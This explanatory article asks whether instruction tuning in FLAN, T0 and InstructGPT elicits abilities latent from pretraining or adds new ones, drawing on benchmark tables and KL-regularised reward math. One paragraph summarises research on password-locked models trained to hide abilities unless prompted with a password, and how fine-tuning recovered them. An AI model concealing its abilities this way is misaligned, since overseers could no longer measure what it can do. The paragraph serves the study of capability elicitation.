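# Instruction-tuned small models that outperform much larger untuned language models, and whether the ability was already there

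## GPT-3, prompting and instruction tuning

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It is trained on a very large sample of writing, most of it from the web, and can continue whatever text a user types in. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which had ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the program) as any earlier model of comparable design. The paper showed that GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do short sums without being trained specifically for those tasks.

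Over the next two years, three projects trained language models a little further on instructions. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) presented FLAN, built at Google. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) presented T0, built by a large collaboration called BigScience. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) presented InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3. Each project's tuned model did better than GPT-3 on most of the tests or in the judgement of human raters, and two of these models were far smaller than GPT-3.

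Many people took these results as evidence that the models had already gained the abilities during their long pretraining, and that the short instruction tuning only made those abilities usable. Whether that follows depends a good deal on what each stage of training does.

### What a base model does with an instruction

Language models handle text as tokens, short pieces that are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. Researchers use tokens to measure both the amount of training text and how much text a model can take in at once, which was 2,048 tokens for GPT-3.

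Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model combines the incoming tokens with its parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for every possible next token. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, and "smaller" in the three comparisons means fewer parameters.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. Training lowers the average of −log p(next token | tokens so far) over the whole body of text. A base model is the model at the end of this stage, before any tuning.

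That formula doesn't refer to what a user wants. Ouyang and colleagues point out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". In one of their examples, the prompt is a request, written in French, for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. Instead of a story, the base GPT-3 returned three more writing assignments, also in French. They were about a child who wants to learn all about the games of the gods and ends up inside one of their stories, a young man's adventure in a distant era, and a schoolchild whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible.

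This is a reasonable prediction, because a line that reads like a writing exercise plausibly comes from a page of writing exercises, where the likeliest next line is another exercise. Given the same prompt, the InstructGPT model with the same number of parameters began a story in which a lost, exhausted frog finds a time machine and is soon hurrying through the sloping streets of an ancient city.

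People who think the ability was already there can point to this example, because GPT-3's continuation was in French and stayed close to the theme. The model had picked up the language and the subject and missed only the kind of text the user wanted. Ouyang and colleagues add that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. In a second example, GPT-3 was given a question about a short computer program and responded with four multiple-choice options, as if continuing an exam paper, though it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. These examples only illustrate the behaviour. The team chose the prompts to show it, though they did not pick among the outputs, and they did not count how often it occurred. InstructGPT was not fully reliable either, and often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

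### The scale of GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the mix, and the rest was books, Wikipedia and a set of pages gathered by following links. About 93% of the words were English.

Brown and colleagues also estimate the computation used to train GPT-3. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, that is roughly 3.14 × 10²³ operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day, the usual unit, is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole day. The estimate leaves out one component of the model, which typically accounts for less than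 a tenth of the operations.

GPT-3 was the largest of eight models, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model took 27.5 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than a hundredth of what the largest needed. The smallest InstructGPT was fine-tuned from a model of that size.

### Prompting with and without examples

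Prompting means wording the input so that the model carries out a task, without changing its parameters. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats it as another name for in-context learning and classifies it by the number of worked examples the user supplies.

In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task, for instance by asking for the English translation of a sentence, without giving any solved examples.

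In few-shot prompting, the user shows the model solved examples before the new problem. For translation, Brown and colleagues listed sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its translation, and ended with a sentence for the model to translate. They typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's 2,048-token context window.

GPT-3 did worse zero-shot than few-shot on several kinds of task. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions that the model must answer from memory, it got 14.4% right zero-shot and 41.5% few-shot. On Natural Questions, a similar set, it got 14.6% and 29.9%. Its score for translating French into English rose from 21.2 to 39.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, its score rose from 59.5 to 69.8. Few-shot examples helped much less on some other tasks,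 adding about one point on questions from high-school English exams and less than half a point on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage.

Wei and colleagues suggest that examples help so much because, without them, a model has trouble with prompts that do not resemble its pretraining text. Brown and colleagues offer a similar guess about WebQuestions. They also note that a bare instruction can be unclear even to a person. For example, someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash may not know what columns it should have.

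Factual questions are the clearest case. A few dozen other questions and answers do not normally contain the answer to the next question, so the model's parameters probably already contained the facts behind the extra correct answers. The inference is weaker for translation or reasoning, because the examples might teach something about the task itself. Brown and colleagues leave open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

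### Three kinds of further training

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data, which changes its parameters. Traditionally, the data all come from one task, often with thousands or hundreds of thousands of inputs and their correct outputs. Brown and colleagues chose not to fine-tune GPT-3 because they wanted to measure what a model could do without special preparation for each task.

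Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, with each task phrased as an instruction. Researchers write templates that turn each entry in an existing dataset into a request and a desired answer. For example, a film review labeled "positive" becomes a question about whether the review is positive or negative, followed by the answer. Researchers hope the model learns to follow instructions in general, so the important test is how it performs on held-out tasks, which are excluded from the tuning data.

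Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. In Ouyang and colleagues' version, contractors first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several model responses to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The reward model scores each response, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted odds that a rater will prefer one response to the other. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce higher-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it had started.

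### Natural language inference

Much of the evidence in FLAN and T0 comes from one kind of held-out task, natural language inference. The model gets a passage and a statement and has to decide whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or does neither.

Brown and colleagues print an example from the Adversarial NLI dataset. Its passage describes Fulton MacGregor, a member of the Scottish Parliament who is liaison officer to the health secretary, Shona Robison. The statement to be judged is that he is her liaison officer and swears she is his best friend. The correct answer is "neither", because the passage supports the first half but gives no information about the friendship. The answer would have been "true" if the statement had stopped after the first half, and "false" if it had denied that he held the post.

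Some datasets, such as RTE, have only two answers, and "false" covers everything the passage fails to establish. In one RTE item, the passage mentions a bet about the top quark, a particle discovered in 1995. The statement says that this was the last of the six quarks predicted by the standard model of physics. The correct answer is "false", whether or not the statement is true, because the passage does not establish it.

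Sanh and colleagues held out natural language inference partly because most people find it intuitive, though hardly anyone has been trained to do it. GPT-3 was bad at it. On Adversarial NLI, where guessing gets about a third of the items right, every smaller GPT-3 model scored at chance even with worked examples. The largest did better on one of the three rounds, where few-shot prompting closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best result at the time. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 was weak more generally at tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text.

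Researchers usually score these items by computing the probability the model gives each permitted answer and taking the most probable one as its choice, rather than having it write an answer. A model therefore cannot fail as GPT-3 did with the frog, by producing some other kind of document. Wei and colleagues describe a flaw in this method: a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying "yes", so that "no" scores highest. Even so, poor scores on natural language inference are harder to attribute to a simple misunderstanding of what the user wanted, which makes a large gain after tuning more interesting.

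### The three comparisons

| Tuned model | Opponent | Measure | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, 137 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion, zero-shot | Scores on 25 datasets, all from kinds of task left out of the tuning | FLAN higher on 20 of 25 |
| T0, 11 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion, zero-shot | Accuracy on 11 datasets from four kinds of task left out of the tuning | T0 equal or higher on 9 of 11 |
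| InstructGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion | Human raters' preferences on prompts from users of OpenAI's models | Raters preferred the smaller model's outputs |

For each dataset, FLAN's count uses the instruction wording that did best on a separate development set. The InstructGPT result comes from each model's win rate against the same opponent, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on responses the contractors wrote.

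The models in the three rows differ greatly in size. FLAN is only about a fifth smaller than GPT-3, so its success is little evidence of whether a small model can beat a large one. It is interesting for its results on the kinds of task left out of its tuning. T0 is about 16 times smaller than GPT-3, and the smallest InstructGPT is more than 100 times smaller.

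## What it means for an ability to be latent or added

When a tuned model beats GPT-3, the score alone doesn't show whether tuning added an ability or only brought out one the model had from pretraining. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a hidden ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with more training data.

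An ability is latent if the pretrained weights support it but ordinary prompting does not reliably bring it out. Elicitation is any change of prompt or sampling, or any light training, that brings out a latent ability. An ability is added if the pretrained model could not practically show it before further training supplied it. Whether the abilities of FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT count as latent or added depends on how one reads "support", "practically" and "light", which are all vague.

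### From an ordinary prompt to out of reach

Behaviours differ in how much work it takes to get them out of a base model. In order of increasing effort:

- The model does the task on an ordinary prompt.
- It does the task on a better prompt.
- It does the task in a few of many samples.
- It does the task after light tuning.
- It does not do the task at any affordable effort.

A better prompt can improve a model's performance, as when GPT-3 scored much higher on WebQuestions with worked examples in the prompt. A prompt can also make a model perform below its best. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, on 158 programming tasks, each preceded by three solved problems. Codex wrote worse code when the solved problems contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. The gap grew with model size, and adding an instruction to write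 correct code helped only a little. A larger base model can therefore fall further short of its own ability than a smaller one.

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated attempts at the same prompt can differ. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) lists scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with automatic tests. Meta's LLaMA-65B solved 23.7% of the problems in a single attempt, but for 79.3% at least one of 100 attempts was correct. For the much smaller BLOOM-560M, the figures were 0.82% and 5.91%. LLaMA could therefore solve most of the problems, though not reliably, while BLOOM failed nearly all of them even with 100 attempts.

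Light tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, so the team knew the abilities were in the weights. Fine-tuning without the password brought back the targeted abilities and other hidden ones, even some behind different passwords. The team warns that the method may fail without high-quality demonstrations to train on. The abilities were also hidden on purpose, and a base model's failure to follow instructions may have a different cause.

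*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Few people would say that a hundred numbers hold a new skill, but it is harder to tell whether ordinary tuning adds one. OpenAI's researchers counted a model as capable of a task if it could be made to do the task by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, or by prompting or another technique that drew on what was latent "rather than adding new capabilities". The second condition is circular, because applying it requires already knowing whether an ability is latent or added. The first condition can allow a lot of training. A billion tokens is only a third of one percent of GPT-3's training text, but it is roughly ten thousand books, which could teach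 a model a good deal.

### Accessible support

Checking whether the base model gives the right answer any probability at all is a poor test of whether an ability is latent, because almost any model would pass. A language model computes its probabilities with a function called the softmax, which gives every possible next token a value above zero, so every sequence of tokens has some probability, however small.

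*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a stricter notion called accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with finite budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and departure from the base model. An answer with a probability of 1% has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples. At a billion samples a second, an answer with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ would take about 32 trillion years to appear, on average.

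Accessible support depends on the base model, the sampling method, how answers are checked and the compute available. Li and Liu call it a diagnostic concept and say there is no unique way to estimate it. The same behaviour could be latent for a laboratory that can draw a million samples and out of reach for a user who tries ten. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) uses a similar notion and adds that finite sampling cannot distinguish a zero probability from a very small one. A run of failures therefore shows only that an answer is hard to reach with that many samples.

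Li and Liu call training that makes behaviours within the accessible support more reliable "capability elicitation", and training that changes the support itself "capability creation". They then describe four regimes:

- **Demonstration-covered elicitation.** The base model already produces the behaviour readily, and the tuning data contain plenty of examples of it. Training mainly makes it steadier.
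- **Tail reweighting.** The behaviour is rare in a single attempt but appears among many samples. Training can make it common, and the resulting jump in scores is easy to mistake for a new ability.
- **Barrier-crossing discovery.** Success requires a series of unlikely intermediate steps, as in long reasoning or the use of several tools in turn. Training has to change how the model generates its attempts, for instance with a search that keeps several partial solutions going or with rewards for useful steps.
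- **Unsupported.** The base model gives the behaviour no probability, so neither demonstrations nor rewards have anything to work with until new data, tools or a different model supply it.

A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, so the unsupported regime is strictly a limiting case, but for practical purposes a probability of 10⁻³⁰ belongs there. Li and Liu write that many forms of instruction following, format control and style can fall under demonstration-covered elicitation. This is plausible, but they don't measure how often base models follow instructions. GPT-3's half-successful attempts at the programming question fit their claim, but the frog story may well belong in the tail.

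### How tuning reweights the base model

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the last stage of InstructGPT's training, has a simple mathematical solution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe it as a Bayesian update with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence. Li and Liu use the same result to distinguish eliciting an ability from creating one.

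Fix one prompt. Let p₀(y) be the base model's probability of answer y, q(y) the tuned model's probability, R(y) the reward, and β the strength of the penalty. The aim is to find the q that maximises

Σ q(y) R(y) − β Σ q(y) log[q(y) / p₀(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the tuned and base models agree and grows as they differ more. Without the second term, as Korbak and colleagues show, the best strategy would be to put all the probability on the single answer with the highest reward.

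The probabilities q(y) must add up to one. The standard way to impose this is a Lagrange multiplier, which means subtracting λ(Σ q(y) − 1) from the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β log[q(y) / p₀(y)] − β − λ = 0

Solving for q(y) gives

q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) × exp(−(λ + β)/β)

The last factor is the same for every answer, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. Calling it 1/Z leaves

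q(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The tuned probability is proportional to the base probability times exp(reward/β). This distribution maximizes the objective because the objective equals β log Z minus β times the divergence of q from this distribution, and a divergence is never negative. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same derivation and applies it to rewards from human preferences and to rewards for answers that a program can check.

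For two answers a and b, Z cancels:

q(a) / q(b) = [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

Training multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward. Suppose a base model follows an instruction 1% of the time and does something else 99% of the time, and suppose every answer that follows the instruction earns the same extra reward. If that extra reward is about 6.9β, the factor is 1,000. The odds go from 1:99 to 1,000:99, and the tuned model follows the instruction 91% of the time. The same factor has very different effects at other starting points:

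| Base probability | Probability after multiplying the odds by 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9.1% |
| One in a million | 0.1% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻²⁷ |

A model can therefore look incapable before training and dependable afterwards even though training only reweighted its answers. An answer with probability 10⁻³⁰ would need an extra reward of about 69β to reach even odds, which the formula allows if β is small enough. But the training algorithm learns from answers the model samples, and it would never sample this one, so the reward would never be applied.

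Korbak and colleagues point out that a user can approximate such a reweighted distribution without any training, by sampling from the base model and discarding unacceptable outputs. In this sense, picking a good answer from many samples achieves the same result as tuning a model to give that answer on the first try.

Korbak and colleagues note that the formula's ideal distribution may lie outside what the network can represent, and that their account does not yet explain some regularities in how reward grows during RLHF. The formula also uses a reward, whereas FLAN and T0 were fine-tuned on correct answers without one. Li and Liu extend the formula to that case by defining the reward as β log[p_demo(y)/p₀(y)], where p_demo is the distribution of answers in the tuning data. The formula then returns p_demo exactly for any tuning data, provided p₀ is above zero, so it only redescribes the result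 of tuning and cannot be evidence that a given ability was latent. Only a measurement of p₀ could show that the ability was latent.

The formula also treats each prompt separately. It gives the best distribution over answers to a prompt that has a reward, but it does not explain why training on some tasks changes the answers to others, as it did for FLAN and T0.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a town elects one of five candidates as mayor after a model's pretraining text ends. If the model knows the candidates but not the result, it might name the winner 20% of the time, so the right name would almost certainly appear in 64 samples. The model would pass a many-samples test by guessing. Qu warns about this problem and recommends checking whether the reasoning in successful samples is valid.

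Tuning on other questions is a better check here. It could improve the model's recall of facts from its earlier training, but not its accuracy about this mayor. Donoway and colleagues work through an extreme version in which the training labels are random and unrelated to the test labels, so a model learns nothing that carries over to new cases. But if the tuning data include the winner's name, tuning has added the fact.

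Donoway and colleagues observe that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable responses to "What is 2 + 2?". One worked example can show which kind of response the user wants. If a model has eight equally likely readings of a task and the example rules out seven, its uncertainty about the task falls by log₂ 8, or three bits. The example doesn't teach the model any arithmetic, so that ability was latent. Similarly, when a model is tuned to end every response with "The answer is X", its scores rise quickly at first as it learns the wording. Any slower gain afterwards has more to do with ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring only the answer itself.

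Qu tested a skill assembled from known parts, using strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. F turns 41702 into 17024, and G then turns that into 47024. Qu trained three small models on F and G separately, until each model did either operation almost perfectly. On 150 new problems that required two to four operations in a row, none of the three models produced a correct solution in 64 attempts per problem.

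Qu then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only fully correct solutions. Two of the models stayed at zero. The third, Google's Gemma-3-1B, rose to 47.6% because, according to its logs, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems before this training, which gave the algorithm something to reward. Supervised examples of combined operations greatly helped the two models that had failed. After training on 100 such examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6.4% of the problems per attempt, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 45.2%.

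By the definitions above, the combined skill is an added ability for the two models that stayed at zero, although they already had its parts. Someone who counts as latent any ability that a hundred examples can bring out would disagree, and the definitions don't fully settle the question. The experiment used small models and an artificial task, and Qu had taught the parts by fine-tuning. Testing for the parts can also mislead, because some models that had met G only inside combined problems used it correctly there but failed almost every time when asked to do G alone.

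If an untrained network, whose parameters are random, spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, it would give any particular 20-token answer a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. It would therefore have every ability if nonzero probability is enough, but practically none by the standard of accessible support. Light tuning is a less clear test, because an untrained network can learn a simple enough task from a modest amount of data. Quick learning is evidence of a latent ability only if a model without the relevant pretraining would learn much more slowly.

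Donoway and colleagues propose measuring this with excess description length. For each training example, they take the model's loss, −log p(correct answer), just before it trains on that example, and subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum of these differences estimates, in bits, how much generalisable information the model learned from the data. A small total alongside a large gain in performance suggests that training elicited an existing ability, while a large total suggests that it taught a new one. They report from companion experiments that teaching a model a relevant skill in advance cut the information it later needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The measure depends on the training algorithm, and their analysis covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning.

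### The argument in premises

The inference that many people drew from FLAN, T0 and InstructGPT can be set out like this:

1. Tuned smaller models beat larger untuned models on tasks that are not in the tuning data.
2. The tuning explains the difference.
3. The tuning was too small to have taught the models those tasks.

Therefore the ability was latent in the smaller model, and the larger model has it too.

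The FLAN and T0 papers report scores on held-out tasks, which are relevant to premise 1. InstructGPT's result supports the premise only if raters' preferences reflect ability and the users' prompts differ enough from the tuning data.

Testing Premise 2 requires comparing the same base model before and after tuning. Comparing T0 with GPT-3 mixes the effect of tuning with every other difference between the two models. If the smaller model was already better than GPT-3 before tuning, its win would not be evidence of what tuning does.

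Evidence about the size and content of the tuning bears on premise 3, as do task complexity (a measure of how short a program for the task can be) and OpenAI's remark that tuning "unlocks" what GPT-3 could already do. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and in many cases only a few bits from a single example. This supports the idea that small amounts of tuning mostly elicit existing abilities, though this still has to be measured for the particular model and task.

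Transfer to tasks outside the tuning data is also evidence for premise 3. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes fine-tuning phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on fewer than 200 million tokens of short Python exercises that used only basic libraries. It reports that the model also became better at using external libraries that the exercises did not cover, and suggests that fine-tuning helped the model reorganise and consolidate knowledge from pretraining. However, the evidence for this wider improvement is qualitative, and the exercises gave the model a lot of practice, so some general programming skill may have been new.

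The step to the larger model rests on a further assumption, that larger models hold whatever smaller ones hold. It is most plausible for InstructGPT, because GPT-3 models of every size learned from the same text. The assumption is weaker when the training data differ. In the HumanEval scores above, Code-LLaMA-7B, which had extra training on code, solved 33.5% of problems in one attempt and 85.9% within 100, more than the nine-times-larger LLaMA-65B on both counts. (The survey collects its figures from different papers and warns that they are not always consistent.)

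Even with the same data, chance affects which abilities a model learns. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that, for some abilities, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into a group that succeeds and a group that fails. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and links sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns certain patterns of attention between tokens. The chance of success rises with size, so a larger model probably has the abilities of a smaller one, but a particular large model can miss an ability that a particular small one happened to learn. All of these models are far smaller than GPT-3, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale to measure how often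 this happens.

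## FLAN: tests on kinds of task left out of training

Wei and colleagues tested whether tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions makes it better at kinds of task left out of the tuning. They started from LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. The paper is best known for comparing the tuned model with GPT-3, but the team also tested untuned LaMDA-PT, which gives something close to a matched comparison where only the tuning differs.

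### Turning datasets into instructions

The team collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 clusters by kind of task. The clusters include natural language inference, translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and closed-book question answering, where the model has to answer from memory. The team wrote ten templates for each dataset. One template for inference has the model decide whether a given premise entails a given hypothesis. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by having the model write a film review with a given sentiment instead of identifying the sentiment of a review.

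When a task had a fixed set of answers, the team added the word OPTIONS to the request, followed by the permitted answers. The list shows the model which wordings count, which addresses the scoring flaw in which a model spreads its probability over many ways of saying "yes".

Instruction tuning mixed all the datasets, with at most 30,000 examples from each, and ran for 30,000 steps, less than 2% of the number in pretraining.

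The base model, LaMDA-PT, scored near zero with these instructions on most tasks that require writing out an answer. When asked to translate "The dog runs" into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". Wei and colleagues therefore gave it the prompts that Brown and colleagues had written for GPT-3, which look more like ordinary web text. The scores before and after tuning thus come from different prompts as well as different parameters. Nobody had adapted the GPT-3 prompts to LaMDA-PT, so its scores may understate what it could do.

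### Holding out whole clusters

Wei and colleagues group datasets into clusters by kind of task, and they count a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data include nothing from its cluster. For example, RTE would not count as unseen for a model tuned on SNLI and MNLI, two large inference datasets, because RTE also tests inference and a good score would show little about new kinds of task. They had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested, so "FLAN" is a set of models, and each score comes from the one that was not tuned on that kind of task.

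Some task clusters nearly duplicate others. Two sentences are paraphrases if each follows from the other, so paraphrase detection is closely related to inference, and the team left both clusters out of training when testing either. They also left out reading comprehension with commonsense when testing plain reading comprehension or commonsense reasoning, and left out both of those when testing it.

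The separation is still imperfect, and Wei and colleagues concede that sorting tasks into clusters is partly subjective. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, counts as reading comprehension, so it stayed in the tuning data when FLAN was tested on inference. In the paper's BoolQ example, the model must say whether "we can conclude" from a passage on citizenship law that someone with a Canadian grandfather can become Canadian. In the Adversarial NLI example, it must answer almost the same question about a paragraph and a statement. Tuning on thousands of BoolQ items therefore gives a model practice at something much like inference, so some of FLAN's gain on the inference tests could have been taught.

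### Scores beside GPT-3 and the base model

FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of the 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. The team picked the best template for each dataset using a small development set, usually of 200 examples. This does not leak test answers, but it uses labelled examples of the held-out task, and FLAN's average over all templates is sometimes much lower than the chosen template's score. On CommitmentBank, an inference dataset, the chosen template scored 83.9% and the average was 64.1%. That test has only 56 items, so each one changes the score by nearly two percentage points.

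The table gives accuracy in percent for a selection of datasets, using the chosen template for FLAN.

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | LaMDA-PT few-shot | FLAN zero-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot | GPT-3 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 39.6 | 39.0 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 36.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 39.3 | 40.7 | 48.5 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| CommitmentBank | 42.9 | 34.4 | 83.9 | 46.4 | 82.1 |
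| RTE | 73.3 | 70.8 | 84.1 | 63.5 | 72.9 |
| BoolQ | 81.0 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 60.5 | 77.5 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 41.8 | 50.6 | 78.4 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
| ARC, challenge set (school science) | 42.0 | 49.4 | 63.1 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual recall) | 3.2 | 22.1 | 20.7 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

The paper's abstract lists BoolQ among the datasets on which FLAN beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin. But LaMDA-PT was already ahead of few-shot GPT-3 on BoolQ before any tuning, and tuning added less than two points. Untuned LaMDA-PT also beat zero-shot GPT-3 on RTE and Adversarial NLI. A good part of FLAN's lead on these datasets comes from its different base model, which weakens the claim that tuning explains the difference. LaMDA-PT's pretraining corpus held 2.49 trillion tokens, almost five times the 500 billion in the corpus from which OpenAI drew GPT-3's training text.

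On the other datasets in the table, LaMDA-PT started behind GPT-3 and overtook it after tuning. The results on factual questions best fit the view that the ability was already there. On Natural Questions, the untuned LaMDA-PT scored 3.2% without examples and 22.1% with a handful of worked examples, while the tuned model scored 20.7% without examples. On the full development set of TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, the corresponding scores were 18.4%, 55.1% and 56.7%. Tuning on other kinds of task can hardly have taught the model the answers to these questions, yet it raised scores about as much as examples did. Tuning and examples together reached 27.6% on Natural Questions, so tuning alone had not brought out everything the model knew.

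The results for inference and school science are less clear. Worked examples did not improve LaMDA-PT's score on the first round of Adversarial NLI, while tuning added about seven points. On OpenBookQA, examples added nine points and tuning added nearly 37. The model may have had abilities that a few examples could not bring out, or the tuning may have taught it something. Changes in the prompt may also have helped, since FLAN's requests list the answer options and the sample request for OpenBookQA supplies the science fact behind the question.

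FLAN's and GPT-3's zero-shot scores on two reading tests, SQuAD 2.0 and DROP, are not directly comparable. Wei and colleagues learned by email from the GPT-3 team that GPT-3's zero-shot prompts for these tests included other solved questions about the same passage. On SQuAD 2.0, FLAN scored 44.2 and GPT-3 scored 59.5.

With so much pretraining text, LaMDA-PT might also have seen the test items. The team searched for strings of words, typically about 13 long, that appeared in both the test items and the pretraining text, and found overlaps for nearly every item in the first two rounds of Adversarial NLI. Almost all of these overlaps were in the passages, which come from Wikipedia, rather than in the statements to be judged. Across the datasets, scores were not generally lower on items without an overlap.

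### Tasks already phrased as sentence completion

Seven of the datasets test commonsense reasoning or coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to). In most of them the model only has to pick the most likely continuation of a text, which it learned to do in pretraining. FLAN's scores, averaged over templates, were better than the base model's on three of the seven.

| Dataset | LaMDA-PT zero-shot | FLAN zero-shot | GPT-3 zero-shot |
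|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 90.0 | 90.6 | 91.0 |
| HellaSwag | 57.0 | 56.4 | 78.9 |
| PIQA | 80.3 | 80.9 | 81.0 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 | 92.2 | 83.2 |
| ReCoRD | 87.8 | 67.8 | 90.2 |
| WSC273 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 88.3 |
| Winogrande | 68.3 | 67.3 | 70.2 |

Two of the three gains are smaller than one point. Choosing the best template adds a gain on Winogrande, where FLAN scores 71.2%, but changes little else. All five datasets on which FLAN did not beat zero-shot GPT-3 belong to this group.

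Wei and colleagues explain the result by saying that instructions are largely redundant when a task already looks like next-token prediction. This fits the elicitation reading well. If an ordinary prompt already brings out the base model's ability, tuning should leave scores about the same. If tuning had mainly improved the model's general reasoning or knowledge, scores on these tasks should have risen too. HellaSwag is the clearest case, because the base model was 22 points behind GPT-3 and tuning did not close any of the gap.

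Two of the datasets fit this pattern less well. In StoryCloze the model picks the ending of a four-sentence story, which is very close to text continuation, yet tuning raised the score by almost 13 points, to above few-shot GPT-3's. On ReCoRD, where the model fills a gap in a sentence about a news story, tuning lowered the score by 20 points. If tuning only brought out latent abilities, it would not cause a loss that large, so it can evidently also make a model worse at something it did well.

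### More kinds of task in the tuning data

The team ran ablations, repeating the experiment with one part of the method changed or removed, to see which parts mattered. In the first, they held out inference, closed-book question answering and commonsense reasoning, and tuned models on one to seven of the other clusters. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose as they tuned on more clusters.

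Wei and colleagues then kept all seven tuning clusters and varied the number of datasets in each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance on held-out tasks by almost 10% on average. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made hardly any difference, which they found striking because they had written ten to keep the model from relying on one wording.

If tuning only switched the model from continuing text to answering requests, the gains should level off after a few clusters. *The Flan Collection* (2023) tests many more tasks. It reports tuning T5 models, a Google family that runs from under 100 million to 11 billion parameters, on random subsets of 8 to more than 1,800 tasks. Scores on MMLU, a held-out set of exam questions in many subjects, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tasks, so each doubling brought a similar gain.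 Only the smallest model, T5-Small, peaked before the full set. On tasks that were in the tuning data, performance peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined.

So tuning keeps adding something long after the model has had plenty of practice at answering requests. The model may be getting better at recognizing which of its abilities a request calls for, which would still be elicitation. It may also be gaining new skills. A random draw of eight tasks may contain nothing like an exam question, but a draw of 1,800 probably contains many, and the model may learn from them how to handle the exam.

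### Harm to small models

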